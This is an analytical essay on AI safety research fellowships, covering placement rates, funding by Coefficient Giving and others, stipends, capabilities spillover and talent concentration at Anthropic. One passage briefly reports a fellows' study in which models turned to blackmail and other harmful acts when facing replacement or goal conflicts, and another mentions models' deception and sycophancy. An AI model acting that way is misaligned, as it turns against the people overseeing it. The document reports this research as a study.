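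How much a fellow's job placement adds to the field depends on how many other good candidates there are. In a spring 2026 review, Weronika Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research fellowships that year. The estimate relied partly on research Żurek had not yet published. Żurek thought the field had a strong supply of junior researchers but too few senior researchers, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can run programs. If so, a junior fellow who takes a job has often displaced another fellow of similar ability.

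Employers' accounts complicate this. Those in Teichman's interviews preferred people who need little supervision, and an employer that selective may leave a post empty if it can't find the right person. In that case, a fellow who meets the standard fills a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. This probably happens more often with people who can work independently than with the average fellow, which is one reason for funders to ask what kinds of job a placement rate includes.

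Several readers of the audit also pointed out that fellowships save employers the cost of finding and testing candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed that a program could be useful in this way even if it caused no additional placements, and suggested asking hiring managers what the same search would have cost them. This benefit is different from bringing new people into the field, and funders can't use a placement rate to distinguish the two.

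AI systems may further reduce the demand for junior researchers. The employers Teichman interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. By August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, had shown that AI agents could reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Many fellowship projects also address a known problem with a clear way to measure progress.

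AI systems have been worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which Anthropic lists among its fellows' publications, tested how well models choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Fellows who can choose good questions may therefore keep their advantage longer than those who mainly run experiments. The published placement rates mostly describe people who looked for jobs before AI agents could do much of this work, so 75% or 80% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of a job for someone starting a fellowship in 2027.

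## Who pays, and which employers gain

Philanthropists pay for most of the independent fellowships, and AI companies pay for their own. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its capacity-building team tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, which funded career advice, conferences and university groups as well as fellowships.

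### The grants to MATS and Constellation

MATS depends almost entirely on Coefficient Giving and its donors. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025. $20.0 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving or from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. In 2024 they gave about 65% of a $6.2 million total. Most of the rest came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that had been MATS's legal and financial sponsor before MATS became independent.

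The earlier grants were for particular cohorts. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 in June 2024 for the sixth and seventh programs, and lists another $2,321,550 for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. A single gift in July 2025 came to $11.8 million.

AI companies give MATS very little directly. OpenAI donated access to its products worth about $120,000 in March 2026, Google gave about $100,000 in computing credits in 2025, and Anthropic gave about $35,000 in 2024. If the companies have influence over MATS, it comes from the mentors on their staff and the jobs they offer, not from donations.

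Constellation has received about $23 million from Open Philanthropy in three sets of grants. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3 million for the Berkeley office, which was used by people from about 20 organizations, including some of the funder's own staff. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* records a later grant of $3.2 million. The largest sum, $16.75 million in June 2024, was for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. The records don't separate Astra's costs from the rest of the center's.

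Smaller programs often rely on Coefficient Giving too. For example, it gave ERA $2.3 million in 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. A program that it turns down has few other sources for a grant of that size.

This may be changing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide for people seeking or giving money, estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety of all kinds. These are its five largest:

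| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the money from all the funders in the guide would fall from a little over 70% to a little under 60%. The estimates are rough, and some grants appear twice because funders give to one another. The new sources also have ties to existing funders and AI companies. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, gets some of its starting money from Moskovitz. Fellowships could come to rely less on one grantmaker and more on fortunes made from AI companies, since the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and some people in the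 field expect Anthropic's staff to become major donors.

### What a fellow gets, and what a place costs

MATS pays fellows $1,250 a week and gives them $2,000 a week for computing. Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month, with about $15,000 a month for computing if they do empirical research. Rumage's 2026 article puts Anthropic's stipend at $3,850 a week, and Anthropic has advertised a computing budget similar to Astra's. Over a whole program, that comes to:

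| Program | Length | Stipend | Stipend per month | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $15,000 | About $5,400 | $24,000 |
| Astra, empirical stream | 5 months | $42,000 | $8,400 | About $75,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | About $67,000 | About $16,700 | About $60,000 |

MATS also provides housing in Berkeley or a housing allowance in London, plus lunch and dinner on working days, which narrows its pay gap with Astra. Anthropic pays about twice as much per month as Astra. People with savings can ignore the difference, but for others the higher stipend may determine which offer they accept, and so which employer gets the first chance to hire them.

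The table leaves out the MATS extension and most of what it costs to run a program, including offices, research managers, selection and mentors' time.

When MATS was raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That seems too low to cover the current benefits. The stipend and computing budget alone total $39,000, and the remaining $1,800 would not cover 12 weeks of housing and meals in Berkeley. Perhaps many fellows don't use their full computing budget, or the benefits were less generous at the time.

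Dividing MATS's 2025 gifts by about 200 fellows a year gives a much higher figure, roughly $104,000 each. This isn't the actual cost per fellow either, because MATS may spend the money over several years and some of it pays for extensions. A donor considering funding a few more places should start from the lower figure, ask for an updated version, and ask whether Coefficient Giving would have paid for those places anyway. Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, even while asking for more.

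### Whether fellows end up making AI more capable

People who worry about this usually start with the fellows who leave safety altogether. In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter speaking for MATS said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities, but didn't give the number of alumni. That would put about 11% of those in either kind of job on the capabilities side. The ratio was better in MATS's 2024 survey, at about 35 to 1 after corrections, but many alumni didn't answer that survey, and the job market has changed since. Clay's 4.5% is not comparable because it only counts people at frontier labs.

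Defenders of fellowships argue that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable because the safety field is so small. In one defender's hypothetical example, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a program adds 500 to each side, capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The MATS commenter guessed that one more safety researcher makes up for about 100 more capabilities researchers, though 10 also seemed possible. On either guess, a ratio of eight to one is an excellent result.

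However, the balance between the two groups may not be what matters. If 500 more capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, safety researchers have a year less to prepare, no matter how many of them there are. The example also assumes that people in safety jobs don't make AI more capable, which critics of the labs dispute.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen (2024) argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn the models into products. A company under competitive pressure can move its safety staff to other work, and they must then comply or leave. A visible safety team also helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and persuade politicians that it is responsible. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* similarly argues that people who plan to join a lab and refuse capabilities work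 misunderstand the lab's priorities.

80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that working at a lab can be the best step for some people, even in a role outside safety. Another reader argued that if a safety-minded candidate turns down a job, the lab will hire someone less concerned about the risks, and that a company's beliefs depend on who works there. The reader also thought colleagues might take a warning more seriously from an ordinary engineer than from someone whose job is safety. The last argument is awkward for funders because, if it is right, some of the alumni on the capabilities side of MATS's ratio may be doing good. Some on the safety side may be doing harm if Ellen is right.

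Fellows' projects are probably better evidence than their job titles. Anthropic describes a project by its fellows in which models from several companies resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. This work is useful to people outside the company and doesn't obviously improve any product. Other projects are harder to classify. In an argument about Anthropic fellows' work, one defender was untroubled by the idea that about a sixth of projects might turn out not to be mainly about safety and another sixth might also help capabilities, since research often leads somewhere unexpected. Funders may reasonably want a lower share, but they would need to read the projects to find out the actual share.

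Programs can also push fellows toward the labs unintentionally. The critic who thought MATS participants were getting worse argued that companies hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money, so a program that tries to please mentors and employers will gradually select for machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research, but thought this was good. They disagree partly about whether people can learn on the job to think about the wider risks, which seems harder at a company whose income depends on a particular conclusion about them.

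### Whether Anthropic gets too many of them

A separate concern is that too many of the safety researchers who do join labs go to Anthropic. In 2024, Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* argued that Google DeepMind might well build the smartest models, because it had plenty of talent and owned its computers, while Anthropic rented computers from companies that could become competitors. Xu therefore thought it mattered a lot that Google DeepMind had a strong safety team. Xu also thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, which could attract more researchers than would be ideal, and had heard secondhand that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind.

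Several readers disagreed. One objection was that strong researchers may do better work when they sit together. One reader guessed that Anthropic gave its safety staff more computing power per person. Others thought that Google DeepMind was too large and bureaucratic for a few more safety researchers to change its decisions. But members of its safety team supported Xu's main point and encouraged people to apply.

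Where another safety researcher does the most good depends largely on how a catastrophe would happen. If one careless company could cause it, the researcher is most useful where there are fewest others. If labs copy one another's published methods, it matters less where the research happens, and a team with good colleagues and plenty of computing power may be the best choice. Xu's argument about who would have the strongest models has held up less well. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were at the frontier too, so wanting to work on the best models is no longer a reason to choose Google DeepMind in particular.

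The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith accepted that the company may already be taking too much of the field's talent. This could lead to groupthink, make people less willing to criticize Anthropic, and leave the field exposed if one company goes wrong. Carlsmith went mainly because this particular work seemed more useful there than anywhere else.

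Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and that a person can do good even inside an organization that is harmful overall. The best-known alternative to working at a lab is to work on slowing or stopping AI development from outside. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but thinks the world also needs to learn how to make advanced systems safe, since a pause would mainly give people time to learn this. People inside a lab can also help with restraint, for example by sharing evidence that a model is dangerous.

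These arguments are strongest for someone with Carlsmith's options. Carlsmith already had a public reputation and negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about work done there. Carlsmith also planned to stay financially able to leave, even if the company's shares lost value. A fellow with one job offer and no savings has much less bargaining power, but can still ask about publication rules before accepting and avoid a lifestyle that only a lab salary can support.

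The case for leaving became more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race, and urged researchers at all the labs to consider calling for different conditions. Coxon didn't work on safety, so the argument wasn't specific to safety staff. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) had already argued against continuing to support Anthropic, partly because the company had shifted its focus toward commercial and military customers.

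Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers backed some of Coxon's claims without resigning. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that researchers could only nudge models toward better behavior. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. This is decent evidence that people can work at a lab and still speak publicly about the danger, but weaker evidence that speaking out changes what the companies build, although OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training, partly in response.

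Only rough estimates of AI safety headcounts are available. In March, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. That estimate isn't broken down by company. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay lists which fellowships supply which labs as one of the questions the alumni data could still answer.

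Anthropic's own program is now large enough to affect which employers gain. If 35% of its roughly 200 fellows joined the company, that would be about 70 people, a large addition to a field of a few hundred. The real number is probably somewhat lower because some fellows have not finished. OpenAI's pilot is much newer, and Google DeepMind may need to recruit more from MATS, Astra and other independent programs. Those programs could therefore help correct the imbalance between labs by inviting more mentors from labs with small safety teams.

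Xu thought the choice between labs mattered less than the choice between a lab and an outside organization, partly because the public might come to distrust anyone who had worked at a lab, especially after an AI disaster, much as some climate activists distrust people from oil companies. A reader pointed out that this had not happened so far. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a nonprofit and then took a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute, and Beth Barnes founded METR after working at DeepMind and OpenAI. Xu replied that the warning was about the future. That possibility is still a reason for people who want to work in government later to think carefully before taking a lab job.

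### A small circle of funders and mentors

The people who pay for fellowships sometimes also mentor the fellows. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors that Constellation lists on an Astra page from 2026, 13 work at Coefficient Giving. Five of the 11 empirical mentors work at Redwood Research, which originally ran Constellation as one of its projects. Grantmakers know a lot about which problems lack people, so they may be very good mentors. But a fellow who doubts the funder's priorities may find it hard to say so to a mentor whose employer could pay for the fellow's next job.

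Former fellows also return as mentors fairly quickly. Aryan Bhatt was an Astra fellow under Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, now runs a team at Redwood, and is listed as a mentor with Shlegeris. Through Astra, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo on what became the "AI 2027" scenario, and they now mentor Astra fellows. Thomas Larsen, a MATS alumnus, works with them at the AI Futures Project, mentors for Astra, and has helped decide grants at the Long-Term Future Fund. Having former fellows as mentors suggests that the programs work and gives newcomers mentors who remember being new. It also means that a few people's views about what matters can spread through several cohorts before anyone outside the group tests them.

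MATS has some protection against this because it considers the diversity of research when choosing mentors. It has also become much more selective, accepting every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. The choice of mentors does more than the choice of fellows to determine which subjects the next generation of researchers studies. A funder who wants to support neglected research could ask which mentors MATS turned down and why.

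Kidd's solution is to start more organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives researchers more status and often better pay than people who start organizations or training programs, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new groups. Applications to MATS were growing 120% a year from mentors and 80% from fellows, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 25%. At that rate the field would be about six times larger in eight years. Kidd wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would take annual growth of about 33% to 78%.

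Kidd helped build MATS and acknowledged the conflict of interest. The critic objected that the most obvious founders from AI safety were those of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, and that growing the field mostly supplies more people to the labs. The critic added that new founders might find it easiest to earn money by selling training environments to those companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups doing this, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and predicted many more such start-ups within a year or two.

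More employers would help junior fellows who can't find a supervisor, and might give them alternatives to Anthropic. But they would do less to spread influence if they all had to apply to Coefficient Giving for their first grant. New organizations with different funders would address both problems, but nonprofit founders can only choose among funders that already exist. For now, the growth of Longview and other grantmakers may do as much for the field's independence as any change in how fellowships choose people.
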